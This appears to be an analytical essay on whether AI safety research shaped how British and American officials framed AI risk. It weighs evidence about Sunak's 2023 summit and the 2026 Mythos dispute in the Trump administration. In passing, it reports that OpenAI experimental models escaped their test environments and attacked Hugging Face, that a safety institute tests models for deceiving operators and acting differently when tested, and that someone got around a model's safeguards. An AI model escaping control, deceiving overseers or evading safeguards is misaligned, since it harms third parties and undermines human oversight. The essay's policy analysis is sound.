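The last item is Sunak's recollection, in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), that the company heads told him AI was improving ever faster and would greatly affect employment, national security and the work of government. He added that the speed of progress had surprised the company heads themselves. The article does not report him saying that they discussed extinction. It also traces the institute to that meeting, but the founding paper traces it to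 the taskforce, which the government had announced a month earlier.

The meeting may still have changed what the taskforce was for. In the May statement it was called the Foundation Model Taskforce, and the company heads agreed to work with it on improving public services as well as on safety. By November it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its safety research went to the new institute, and the work on public services stayed in the ministry.

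### Three explanations

The hypotheses have to exclude one another, so each must include a clear claim about whether the government would have spoken of existential risk without the safety literature.

- Events alone: ChatGPT and the progress behind it led ministers to speak of existential risk. They would have done so without meeting the company heads, and if nobody had written about loss of control.
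- Company access alone: the company heads persuaded ministers with warnings based on their own experience of building AI. They would have given the same warnings, to the same effect, if the safety literature had not existed. ChatGPT may have made ministers readier to listen.
- Safety concepts: events, company access or both won the ministers' attention, but they spoke of existential risk because existing writing had identified that danger. Without it they would have spoken of jobs, disinformation and weapons.

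The list omits research alone because the government already had the concepts in 2021, and they did not lead to a prime minister's speech or a summit until much else had changed. It also omits Sunak's wish for prestige, which could have accompanied any of the three and belongs with the question of his motives.

The third explanation could be true even if Sunak never read any safety research and his civil servants never mentioned it. If Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had learned to fear extinction from researchers, the research reached him partly through their meeting with him. If they had come to fear it by watching their own models improve, the meeting supports the second explanation. Much of the dispute therefore depends on what the three had read years earlier.

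### What the clues are worth

The table groups clues that partly repeat each other. For example, the civil servants who drafted the white paper may have taken the idea from the 2021 strategy, and Russell was probably talking about the same group of officials, so these three items count as one clue. The last three columns give the probability of finding each clue under each explanation, given the clues in the rows above. The ranges are illustrative judgments made by someone who already knew what the documents contained, so none of the clues is a successful prediction.

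| Clue | Who drafted it | Kind of test | Events alone | Company access alone | Safety concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official papers named the danger before the meeting of 24 May, and Russell said civil servants had warned of it | The Office for AI, then the technology ministry; Russell | Between a hoop test and a straw in the wind | 0.3–0.5 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.6–0.8 |
| The company heads feature in the joint statement, in Sunak's reasons for acting and in his recollection | Downing Street with the companies; Sunak and his speechwriters | Straw in the wind | 0.2–0.3 | 0.7–0.8 | 0.4–0.6 |
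| The speech repeats the extinction statement word for word | Sunak's speechwriters, quoting a text that Krueger had proposed | Smoking gun for the source of the words; otherwise a straw in the wind | 0.1–0.2 | 0.3–0.4 | 0.4–0.5 |
| The founding paper combines ChatGPT with loss of control | The technology ministry, with a foreword by Donelan | Straw in the wind | 0.3–0.4 | 0.2–0.3 | 0.3–0.4 |

The first clue would be a true hoop test if the concepts could have reached ministers only through the civil service. They could also have come through the companies, so the explanation might be true even without any early official papers. The papers could also exist even if the concepts made no difference, since governments often record a risk and then ignore it.

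The second clue supports the company-access explanation. In his speech, Sunak argued that when "so many of the biggest developers" warn of such risks, leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously. But a prime minister persuaded by the safety literature might also cite developers, because a warning from the people who make a product sounds more convincing than one from a professor.

The verbatim quotation gets little weight in the third row because it does little to separate the second explanation from the third. It leaves no doubt about where the sentence came from, but the company heads had signed the statement too, so a prime minister who cared only about their opinion would also have had good reason to quote it.

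The founding paper is weak evidence for a different reason. By November the taskforce had recruited AI safety specialists, who would have proposed tests for deception and self-copying no matter what had first persuaded Sunak. Company access alone explains the reference to ChatGPT slightly less well.

### A sceptic and a sympathiser

Suppose a sceptical analyst gives the safety concepts a prior of 0.2 and each rival 0.4. For every clue, she uses the top of the range for the rivals and the bottom for the safety concepts. Bayes' rule then requires her to multiply each prior by its four probabilities:

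> Events alone: 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.0048
> Company access alone: 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.0192
> Safety concepts: 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.0058

She divides each result by the total, 0.0298, to get her posteriors. A sympathetic analyst starts with priors of 0.5 for the safety concepts and 0.25 for each rival, and uses the opposite end of every range.

| | Events alone | Company access alone | Safety concepts |
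|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic, before the clues | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Sceptic, after | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Sympathiser, before the clues | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Sympathiser, after | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.93 |

The sceptic doubts that safety research changed officials' views almost exactly as much as when she began, although she now largely rejects the explanation that events alone changed them. The sympathiser is nearly certain that the research had an effect. Both did the arithmetic correctly and used numbers within the ranges, so the claim remains open on this evidence.

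The sceptic and the sympathiser disagree about the clues as well as the prior. The sceptic would end at 0.77 if she kept her prior but accepted the sympathiser's reading of the clues, and at 0.49 if she accepted only the sympathiser's prior. The early official papers make the largest difference of any clue, since accepting the sympathiser's figures for them alone would take her from 0.19 to 0.35. The two could therefore make progress by reading a sample of older British strategies to see how often they mention a remote danger without any effect on later policy.

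Both analysts are also caricatures, because a fair-minded person would not lean the same way on every clue. With equal priors and the middle of each range, the posterior probability is 0.64 for the safety concepts, 0.30 for company access alone and 0.06 for events alone. This mildly supports the claim, but the result is only as reliable as the ranges used to calculate it.

### The words, the motive and the timing

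The three questions in this heading have different answers, and much of the public argument about Sunak's conversion runs them together.

The source of the words is close to certain. Sunak told his audience that he was quoting a statement by AI experts, and the text matches. The 2021 strategy cites its sources in footnotes. Donelan's foreword contains a third trace, a quotation from the mathematician I. J. Good: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." It comes from a 1965 paper in which Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it told them how to keep it under control. Whoever chose the quotation had read either that paper, one of the founding texts of AI safety, or a later work that quoted it.

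However, the extinction statement is a single sentence that gives no argument, and it came from an organisation that lists advocacy among its activities, so it is not conceptual safety work. Many of those who signed it had done such work, and the statement might have made little sense to the public without decades of writing on the subject. But an investigator who credits the quotation to research has to show separately that the research led to the statement.

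The evidence about understanding is mixed too. Clifford's phrase "new species" conveys that AI might surpass us, but not why its developers would fail to control it. He also said people "in the industry" distinguish between near-term and long-term risks, which suggests companies as a source of the distinction as much as universities. The institute's list of tests is much closer to the literature because it includes deceiving operators and resisting intervention, which are specific ways control could fail.

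It is far less clear why Sunak adopted the idea. His stated reason was the developers' warnings, and he also gave them a central place in his 2026 recollection. But he was recalling events three years later, and he left out the danger he is supposed to have learned about from the developers. The joint statement shows that existential threats came up at the meeting but not who raised them.

He also had political reasons, and there are clear signs that the theme suited him. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill credited him with attempting global leadership, while noting that critics found the summit too focused on doom. A photograph with the article shows Sunak delivering the October speech in front of the slogan "Long-term decisions for a brighter future". Near the end of the speech he asked listeners to trust him "to make the right long-term decisions". He also promised that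 leadership in safe AI would bring jobs and investment.

Self-interest explains the order of events less well. We would expect ministers seeking votes to move before their civil servants, but the white paper's box and Russell's remark both suggest that the civil servants moved first. Russell was not neutral, because he wanted stricter rules and the officials' warnings matched the argument of his own book. However, the white paper independently supports his account.

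Jacobs's test of sacrifice is inconclusive too. Sunak asked the companies for voluntary access to their models and imposed no legal duties, which placed little burden on them. But he committed £100 million to the taskforce and invited China to the summit, although he expected criticism for the invitation. Those choices are easier to understand if he thought the danger was at least partly real, but they would also make sense for a host who wanted a large summit.

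The safety literature explains the timing least well. *Human Compatible* came out four years before the speech, and the government first cited it two years before the speech. Between 2021 and 2023, however, ChatGPT appeared, the company heads came to Downing Street, and hundreds of well-known people signed the one-sentence statement on AI risk. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) described policymakers in June as panicked, with the statement fresh in their minds and no settled response to the new chatbots. Donelan's comparison with Sputnik also suggests that events drove the timing, though ministers like to attribute their decisions to great events.

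The literature could have been necessary to the result without explaining when it happened. If the third explanation is correct, the events of 2022 and 2023 determined when ministers paid attention, while the research determined which danger they saw.

### Whether the frame lasted

Sunak lost office in July 2024. In February 2025 Keir Starmer's Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which lets an investigator test how much of the frame depended on Sunak. If he had adopted it purely for prestige, a successor from a rival party would have had good reason to drop it.

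Some observers thought Starmer had done so. The Stack's *UK.gov takes a sharp right on AI governance* treated the new name as the end of Sunak's ambition to lead on responsible AI, and noted that Britain had just joined the United States in rejecting an international agreement at a summit in Paris. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) refers in its subtitle to British policy taking "a sharp turn". Only the year before, at a summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea had announced that 16 companies would identify, assess and manage the risks of their AI.

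The institute's work changed less than its name. In 2023 it had planned to test for misuse, harms to society such as bias, weak safeguards, and loss of control. According to The Stack, the change meant that the government had stopped worrying about bias, the typical concern of the older frame. But in 2026 The New York Times found the institute studying whether AI models detect when they are being tested and behave differently as a result. This question about deception comes directly from the literature on loss of control. The institute had about 100 staff by then, and its chief technology officer was also advising Starmer.

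This counts somewhat against the idea that the frame was only Sunak's bid for attention, but it doesn't show that research caused him to adopt the frame. An organisation with a budget and specialist staff tends to continue its work regardless of why it was created, and the security services may have valued its tests of hacking and weapons knowledge enough to protect the rest of its work.

Some parts of the frame may also have lasted longer than others. "Security" suggests a danger from hostile people who use AI, whereas "loss of control" suggests one from the systems themselves and from developers who cannot restrain them. If ministers now mean the danger from hostile people, the frame's cause and responsible party have changed, even though the institute still tests for both dangers. To find out, an investigator would code Labour ministers' speeches and strategies for danger, cause, responsibility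 and remedy, as for 2021 to 2023.

### What would settle the rest

The missing evidence that would be easiest to collect is already public. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei have given interviews and written about AI for years, and an investigator could look for the first time each of them described a risk of extinction and where he said he got the idea. Suppose at least two of them got it from safety researchers. The chance of finding this might be 0.5 if the safety concepts were necessary, 0.1 if company access alone explains the change, and 0.3 if events alone explain it. The sceptic's probability for the safety concepts would then rise from 0.19 to 0.46. If all three had described the danger before they encountered the safety literature, the sympathiser would have to reconsider.

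Four sets of internal records would help with the remaining links:

- Drafts of the 2021 strategy, with comments from the Office for AI and the AI Council, the expert group that helped to prepare it. These could show who proposed the sentence on non-aligned AGI, and whether the footnotes to Russell came before or after it.
- Drafts of the white paper's box on existential risk, and any advice to Donelan about whether to mention the subject in her foreword.
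- The briefing note for the meeting of 24 May, the minutes, and successive versions of the joint statement. If the briefing had already explained how developers might lose control, Sunak had the argument before the company heads arrived. If a company added "existential threats" to the statement, the phrase is poor evidence of what he believed.
- Drafts of the October speech. A draft that explained loss of control before anyone inserted the extinction statement would suggest that the argument mattered more than the list of signatories.

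Officials may withhold much of this as internal policy advice, which makes interviews more important. Clifford would be a good first interview because he could say what he had read and what he told Sunak. The civil servants who worked on both the strategy and the white paper could say whether their warnings reached ministers, as Russell claimed, and what the ministers replied. The early interviews should also include a lobbyist for one of the three companies.

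The interviewer should speak to Sunak last and, before mentioning research, ask what worried him about AI at the start of 2023 and then in June. If he described the danger of losing control of AI in his own words and remembered who had explained it to him, that would be better evidence than anything in the speech. The interviewer could then show him the white paper's box and ask whether he had seen it before he met the company heads.

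## A second case: the United States in 2026

Reporters documented events and lobbying far better in the American dispute of 2026 than anyone did in Britain. They learned who phoned the president, which warnings reached the Treasury, and when, so the case shows what a strong rival explanation looks like. The claim to test is that conceptual safety work was a necessary part of why senior officials under President Donald Trump came to see advanced AI as dangerous.

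Most of the evidence is journalism based on accounts from unnamed officials, who had reasons to make their own side look prudent. Several articles repeat the same report, so an investigator has to count them as one piece of evidence.

### From Mythos to "Super Intelligence"

In early April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to a few dozen organisations, to help them fix their systems. On 7 April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of major banks to discuss it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Ten days later Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026)).

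On a call that month, Vice President JD Vance told the heads of the largest AI companies that such models threatened small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. The Wall Street Journal report *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) described this as a shift from the administration's earlier talk of beating China and removing barriers.

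Officials then drafted an executive order. Its most disputed provision was a voluntary scheme in which companies would give the White House early access to new models so that it could evaluate their hacking abilities (WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*). On 21 May, Trump cancelled the signing a few hours before it was due. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former "AI czar", had phoned him to object, according to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), which summarised Politico's reporting. Trump signed a reduced version on 2 June. Gizmodo noted that the final order allowed less time for reviewing a model than an earlier draft, which had reportedly allowed 90 days.

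In July, OpenAI's experimental models broke out of their test environments, reached the internet and together attacked Hugging Face, a site that stores code. By August, the White House was working with companies on undisclosed safety measures, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that senior officials were meeting almost daily to plan possible guardrails (carried by the Hindustan Times as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, 2026).

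On 12 September Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, but two days later Trump published six posts in which he called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. On 29 September he signed an order that replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

### How well the event explains the fear

Mythos explains both what Bessent came to fear and when. He called in the bankers the week the model was announced, and he feared its skill at breaking into computer systems.

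*Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) traces Bessent's concern partly to banks, which had warned him that advanced models could endanger critical infrastructure, including the Federal Reserve systems through which they pay each other. One of those systems, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. Banks had worried about an outage for years and had worked with the Treasury and the Federal Reserve on alternatives. Bessent therefore already had this danger in mind when Mythos made it seem more urgent. This explanation doesn't depend on any argument from the safety literature.

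Ramkumar and colleagues reported that a White House briefing on the latest models also helped to cause Vance's alarm. An investigator would want to see the briefing's slides. If they included a section on why developers might lose control of their models, safety research could have reached Vance through the briefing, a route the published reports don't show.

Safety research is more likely to have influenced the remedy officials proposed than their view of the danger. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the planned oversight to the way the Food and Drug Administration clears new drugs. Safety researchers had argued for years that models should be tested before release, but the Biden administration had also planned to review models before release, so officials could have inherited the idea from it. The tests in the draft order also measured how well a model could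 hack, not whether it shared its developers' goals. Another draft, which stalled, would have had AI companies regulate themselves through their own body (The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). American stockbrokers already answer to such a body, so this remedy may have come from finance.

The July incident is the event through which the safety literature is most likely to have influenced officials. Models had escaped their developers' control, as researchers had warned they might. Al Bayan's *ترامب يرى «دجاجة تبيض ذهباً»* (2026) ("Trump sees a hen that lays gold"), an Arabic summary of a New York Times report, says the summer's surprises made risks look real that many had dismissed a year earlier as exaggeration by pessimists. This is roughly what "event read through research" predicts. Officials could recognise the incident as an example of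 what researchers had warned about if they had heard the warnings; otherwise they might have seen only a badly secured test.

However, the dangers that even the administration's AI enthusiasts now took more seriously were attacks on infrastructure, biological threats, attacks on nuclear command systems, job losses and financial instability. The list doesn't include an AI that pursues its own goals. The escape seems to have convinced officials that AI was powerful, and they then worried about what it could do to things they were already responsible for. The list is one newspaper's summary of another's interviews, so minutes of the near-daily meetings could easily overturn this reading.

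### What Vance had read

Vance is the only senior official known to have read a particular piece of conceptual safety work. In May 2025, nearly a year before Mythos, he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he worried about advanced AI and had read the paper by a recent guest on Douthat's podcast, though he had not listened to the episode. The guest was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The paper, "AI 2027", describes a scenario in which companies automate AI research and build systems that deceive them, and in one of its two endings AI kills nearly everyone.

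Vance did not name the scenario in the interview, so we can identify it only from who the guest was, but it is hard to think what else he could have meant. He had no reason in 2025 to invent a source for fears he would express in 2026, so his remark is better evidence of his exposure to the scenario than a recollection made after Mythos would have been.

Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. This was partial agreement, since he accepted that there was something to worry about but doubted the remedy because he also saw AI as an arms race. "AI 2027" itself describes a race with China, so his answer doesn't show that he had rejected or misunderstood it.

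Vance's reported words on the April call were about local governments that could not defend themselves against cyberattacks, and included nothing from the "AI 2027" scenario, such as AI that deceives its makers. An investigator might start with a probability of 0.4 that reading "AI 2027" contributed to his alarm. Because the call was about hacking, Vance might have talked only about hacking even if the scenario had influenced him. The chance of the reported words might therefore be 0.5 if the scenario contributed and 0.8 if it did not. The probability that it contributed then falls from 0.4 to about 0.29, so his words are mild evidence against influence.

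The scenario may have made Vance more willing to believe the briefing. But Bessent, who isn't known to have read the scenario, became alarmed in the same month about much the same danger, so reading it was evidently not necessary. Reading it also wasn't enough to make someone favour regulation. By September Vance was suggesting that the companies' wish for rules might be a Trojan horse, according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026). On the day of the renaming order, he praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

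If the argument reached officials but they didn't agree with it, lack of exposure can't explain why they didn't act. The contribution story breaks at a later step, either private adoption or public framing. The argument may still have affected them, because someone who rejects a conclusion can take the next warning more seriously.

Sacks is a clearer example than Vance. He knew enough about the people who warned of AI catastrophe to call them a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he said on his podcast that Mythos was not an existential threat as long as everyone used such tools to strengthen their defences. Trump had at least heard the conclusion. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) quoted posts in which he mocked the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". The literature's argument is about developers who can't reliably control what their systems aim for, and it doesn't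 depend on marching robots. So in his case the chain may have broken at understanding rather than at acceptance.

### One event, several dangers

All these officials faced the same model in the same spring but reached different views, which suggests that the event alone did not determine how they saw it. Raw Story, summarising The Atlantic, described Wiles and Bessent as open to regulation, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the federal government not to interfere. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut ties with Anthropic because it would not drop safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous killing.

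Jacobs compares people with similar interests but different exposure to an idea. Bessent and Lutnick are close to the reverse case, with similar exposure but different interests. Both were wealthy financiers before they joined the cabinet, and neither is known to have read safety research, so exposure to it can't readily explain why they disagreed. Their disagreement is easier to explain by the offices they hold, since Bessent is responsible for the financial system and hears from bankers who fear a payment failure, whereas Lutnick's department promotes American business.

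But the office an official holds is also an incomplete explanation. In June the Commerce Department, which Lutnick ran, imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, a version of the same model for wider commercial use. The controls were probably the harshest step the government took against any AI model that year. Fortune (2026) reported that they followed the discovery of a way around Fable's safeguards. A department can use its powers whatever its head thinks of regulation, and it isn't clear who wanted the controls.

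Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic shows how much an official's position and interests can affect what he sees as a danger. He runs the department with the most to gain from powerful AI, and he saw Anthropic as an obstacle because it wanted to limit how the armed forces used its AI. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", treating its safeguards as part of the problem. But his complaint was about a contract, so it provides little evidence of what he thought of Mythos's abilities.

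Self-interest could also explain some of the alarm. The June order gave the Treasury a new clearinghouse for cyber threats, and Bessent called himself "one of the point people on our AI policy". *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that he had also complained that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was moving too slowly. An ambitious minister would behave in much the same way as a worried one. But Bessent summoned the bankers weeks before the clearinghouse existed, and Powell, who had no stake in the White House's quarrels, joined him. People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that Powell's presence showed that the concern was about the whole financial system, not the administration's earlier fights with Anthropic.

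For Trump, interest and lobbying are the strongest explanation. People who had discussed AI with him privately said he feared that a slowdown would crash the markets and cause a recession. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia told him that the greater danger was China overtaking the United States. When Trump dropped the May order, he gave the same reason, saying it could reduce the American lead over China. The call from Sacks, the cancellation and the matching reason make a good case that lobbying weakened the policy.

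That case concerns the policy more than the frame, because Trump favoured fast development long before Sacks called. It also doesn't explain why other officials had drafted an order. Electoral motives explain Trump's position less well, because many of his supporters favoured AI rules, according to the headline of *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

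Staff changes are another rival explanation. By June, Sacks was stepping back from daily work on AI and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was preparing to leave, so influence moved to a wider group of officials (Axios, *Inside the White House's AI power center*, 2026). The White House could therefore have become more cautious without anyone in it changing their mind. But staff changes can't explain why Bessent and Vance became alarmed in the spring, since both had held their posts for over a year.

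### An event that researchers helped to make

Concerns about AI safety shaped how the government learned of Mythos, so the event and the research are not purely competing explanations. Former OpenAI staff who were worried about AI safety founded Anthropic, and the company decided who could use the model and how to describe it. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of safety concerns. A company without those concerns might have sold the same model as a tool for programmers, and Bessent might have learned of its abilities only after an attack.

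If so, the two explanations are inclusive, because safety research shaped the company, which in turn shaped the event that alarmed the officials.

This route is plausible, but it makes influence too easy to claim. It works only if two things are true. First, safety ideas must have changed what Anthropic did with Mythos. The risk of lawsuits alone might make any company hesitate to sell a tool that could break into banks. OpenAI also limited access to a model with similar abilities, after consulting the administration, which suggests that a cautious release did not depend on Anthropic's beliefs. But OpenAI may have been copying Anthropic, and many of its staff knew the same safety literature.

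Second, the manner of the release must have mattered to officials. If tests by the Treasury's own experts would have led Bessent to call in the bankers even after an ordinary product launch, the company's warning added little. An investigator could compare how quickly officials reacted to Mythos and to a model with similar abilities but a quieter release, if one exists.

If both hold, the research contributed to officials' alarm about hacking, but that does not mean it gave them the idea that AI might escape its developers' control. The July incident is similar. The public knew about it because OpenAI reported it. Researchers who had argued for years that companies should disclose such failures may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to report it, but nobody seems to have traced that decision.

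### Whether the warnings were self-serving

The New York Times' *Bessent and Powell's A.I. Anxiety* noted that sceptics called the restricted release of Mythos fearmongering or marketing. Describing a model as too dangerous to sell can make it sound impressive, and rules written around the largest developers could burden their smaller competitors. Anthropic had money at stake, as it was valued at $965 billion and planned to list on the stock market. It had also funded a political group that backs candidates who favour tighter AI rules. Sacks and his fellow podcasters went further, suggesting that September's warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and to competition from open-source AI (Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*).

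The newsletter replied that the regulators' meeting with the bankers showed the concerns were real. That is a fair answer to the charge that nobody serious believed the warnings, but a weak answer to the charge that they were marketing, because effective marketing could also have led to such a meeting. The July incident is better evidence because it involved a competitor's models and embarrassed the company that reported it.

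Anthropic's losses also make it less likely that its warnings were purely a sales tactic, though they don't show that self-interest played no part. Export controls kept Mythos and Fable off the market while the company negotiated, and Trump attacked Amodei by name. A cynical company would be unlikely to choose these consequences, but Anthropic could not have foreseen all of them. The Pentagon's label was a response to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not to its warnings about Mythos.

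For the claim about research, Anthropic's sincerity matters less than whether it would have issued the same warnings without the safety literature.

### A word from the literature

"Superintelligence" is the title of Bostrom's 2014 book and a central term in writing about loss of control. An investigator who searched government documents for such terms would find a huge increase in their use after 29 September 2026, and could mistake it for the field's greatest success.

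The match is weak evidence even that the word came from researchers. AI companies had been using it for years, and Meta, whose chief executive Trump listened to, named a division after it in 2025. Trump also uses the word more broadly than the literature, where superintelligence means a system far more capable than people at almost everything. According to the summary in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), the order uses it to replace the general term for the whole technology, which would include spam filters.

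The rest of the frame differs even more, as a comparison with Trump's public statements that month shows.

| Part of the frame | Safety literature on loss of control | Trump, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | AI that people can no longer correct or stop | A slowdown that gives up the lead over China |
| Cause | Developers cannot reliably give systems the goals they intend | A "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres |
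| Who is responsible | The companies building the most powerful systems | Critics of AI, including Amodei |
| Remedy | Testing before release, or limits on development | Fast development under a "strong and smart" president |

A week before the order, Trump had promoted "super intelligence" while dismissing warnings of an apocalypse (Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026)). He seems to have liked the term because it sounds triumphant. He used it without the concerns found in the research literature, whereas British officials who borrowed the literature's terms also took up at least some of its concerns, such as testing for deception.

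### A verdict for each official

The verdicts below are about whether safety research directly influenced how each official saw the danger. They don't settle whether it influenced officials indirectly, through Anthropic's handling of Mythos.

| Official | Best-supported explanation | Did safety research contribute directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent | Mythos, bankers' warnings and responsibility for the financial system | Probably not |
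| Wiles | Mythos, Bessent's concerns and a meeting with Amodei | Unknown; it depends on what Amodei told her |
| Vance | A briefing on new models and fear for local services | Possibly, by making him readier to listen |
| Cairncross | Mythos and his office as cyber director | No sign of it |
| Sacks | Existing opposition to regulation, which matched his interests as an investor | He knew of the warnings and rejected them |
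| Lutnick | The outlook of a department that promotes business | Too little evidence |
| Hegseth | The armed forces' wish to use AI without a supplier's limits | No sign of it |
| Trump | Fear for the economy, rivalry with China and pressure from industry | He had heard the conclusion and rejected it |

Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* took a more generous view, arguing that the administration had come to realise that the safety concerns were more than hand-wringing. That may be true of the concern about hacking, but bankers and security experts shared that concern, so officials need not have learned it from safety researchers. There is much evidence of direct influence only in Vance's case, and even there the figures above make it less likely than not.

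The dispute continued into October, when Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Bessent as members (Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its task was to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" (Curi (2026), *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). Because an intelligence chief leads it, the group seems more likely to focus on foreign threats than on developers losing control of AI. A request from the group for evidence that models share their developers' goals would be a reason to raise the estimates for its members.

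Wiles has since left her post, after directing the departments working on AI for eight months (The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*). She would now be the most useful person to interview, since she heard from both Amodei and Bessent. Documents may be harder to get. In November, sources told the Associated Press that officials at the government's AI testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). Informal reports may leave no written record of which arguments the centre's experts passed on, so an investigator should not infer much from a shortage of documents from those months.

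## Judging how much the research mattered, and which research

An investigator could be certain that safety research made Vice President Vance more willing to listen to warnings about AI without knowing how much more willing. Funders choosing between projects need to know how large an effect was, and they usually also want to know which paper, author or organisation deserves the credit.

### Confidence and size

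The posterior probability that research contributed covers contributions of every size, from one borrowed phrase to a whole policy. As Ton, Mayne and colleagues (2019) point out in *Contribution Analysis and Estimating the Size of Effects*, updating it therefore doesn't show how large the effect was. For the strategy unit, the evidence could be strong or weak whether the contribution was small or large.

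| | Small contribution | Large contribution |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | A complete drafting log shows that the unit copied its definition of "loss of control" from one of the papers, after it had already decided to propose testing before release | Minutes show the head of the unit using the papers' argument to withdraw a finished strategy that left out loss of control |
| Low confidence | The strategy cites one of the papers in a footnote to an annex | The minister reversed the ministry's approach to AI a month after a private dinner with one of the papers' authors, and neither will discuss it |

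From the drafting log, an evaluator might assign a probability of 0.95 that the papers contributed and only 0.2 that the dinner did. But if the copied definition saved the unit a month of work, while the dinner, if it mattered, brought the new approach forward by two years, then multiplying each gain by its probability gives an expected gain of about one month for the definition and almost five for the dinner. A funder who ranked the two by confidence alone would put the papers first, even though the dinner had the larger expected effect.

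Bayes' rule can help estimate the size of the research's effect if the hypotheses specify sizes. An investigator could compare "the papers brought the change forward by more than a year" with "the papers brought it forward by less than three months", and look for clues that are more likely under one than the other. Most of the clues discussed so far, such as the port scenario in a draft, are about equally likely under both.

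### Four meanings of "important"

Mayne thought that evaluators should ask how important a programme was compared with other causes. It is one of the questions listed in BetterEvaluation's *Remembering John Mayne*, along with whether the results will last and whether the programme would work elsewhere. But Mayne (2019), in *Assessing the Relative Importance of Causal Factors*, argued that the question probably has no quantitative answer. The evaluator has to decide which causes to compare and what "important" means, and Mayne suggested four possibilities. Applied to the strategy unit, they might work as follows:

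- Perceived influence: officials rank the papers, the chatbot and the executives by how much each affected them.
- Roles: the chatbot got the unit's attention, the papers supplied the danger, and the adviser connected the two.
- Money spent: the papers cost £200,000 and the companies' lobbying cost £5 million.
- Constraints on change: the investigator asks which obstacle was hardest to overcome. If officials were already paying attention but had no account of how developers could lose control, the papers removed the main one.

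These measures can rank the research differently. Officials might remember the chatbot best, while the papers rank higher when constraints are compared. Perceived influence is the easiest to collect, but officials forget where their ideas came from. In *Revisiting Contribution Analysis*, Mayne also denied that stakeholders' opinions were central to a contribution claim. Spending measures effort rather than effect, but a funder needs it to compare the cost of different ways of reaching officials. For a single ministry, roles and constraints seem the most informative because an investigator can check them against drafts and minutes.

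A programme's effect is easier to quantify when it reaches many similar people or firms. Ton and colleagues describe an evaluation of a programme supporting private businesses in Ethiopia. The evaluators surveyed firms and compared the profits of supported and unsupported ones. They also gave each supported firm a "contribution score", which combined how much the firm had changed with how much influence its managers thought the programme had. They then used case studies to check whether the programme had improved the services that firms used, and found that it had in only some sectors. The evaluators applied the gains to those sectors in a model of the Ethiopian economy, which gave a lower and an upper estimate of the jobs created.

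The strategy unit has perhaps a dozen officials, too few for this kind of survey. An investigator can still copy two features of the Ethiopian design by using the case evidence to decide where an effect is plausible and by reporting a range. Ton and colleagues accept that when causes work only in combination, nobody can quantify the contribution of any one of them.

### What would have happened otherwise

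To estimate how much difference the research made, the investigator has to describe what the unit would have done without it. Mayne's view of whether contribution analysis could and should answer questions about the size of a contribution changed over time, according to Palenberg's *Causal Claims in Contribution Analysis* (2023). A funder can hardly avoid those questions. Three alternatives for what the unit would have done matter most.

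| Without the research, the frame would have | What the research achieved | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Never changed | The whole of the new frame, for as long as it lasts | Similar units that had the chatbot but not the argument, and kept the old frame |
| Changed later | The time gained | The dates when unbriefed units changed, and the date of the next planned strategy |
| Changed in another form | The difference between the two frames | Drafts from before the briefing, and the frames that unbriefed units adopted |

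If the unit would have adopted the same frame at the same time anyway, the research made no difference, even if the idea reached the unit through that research.

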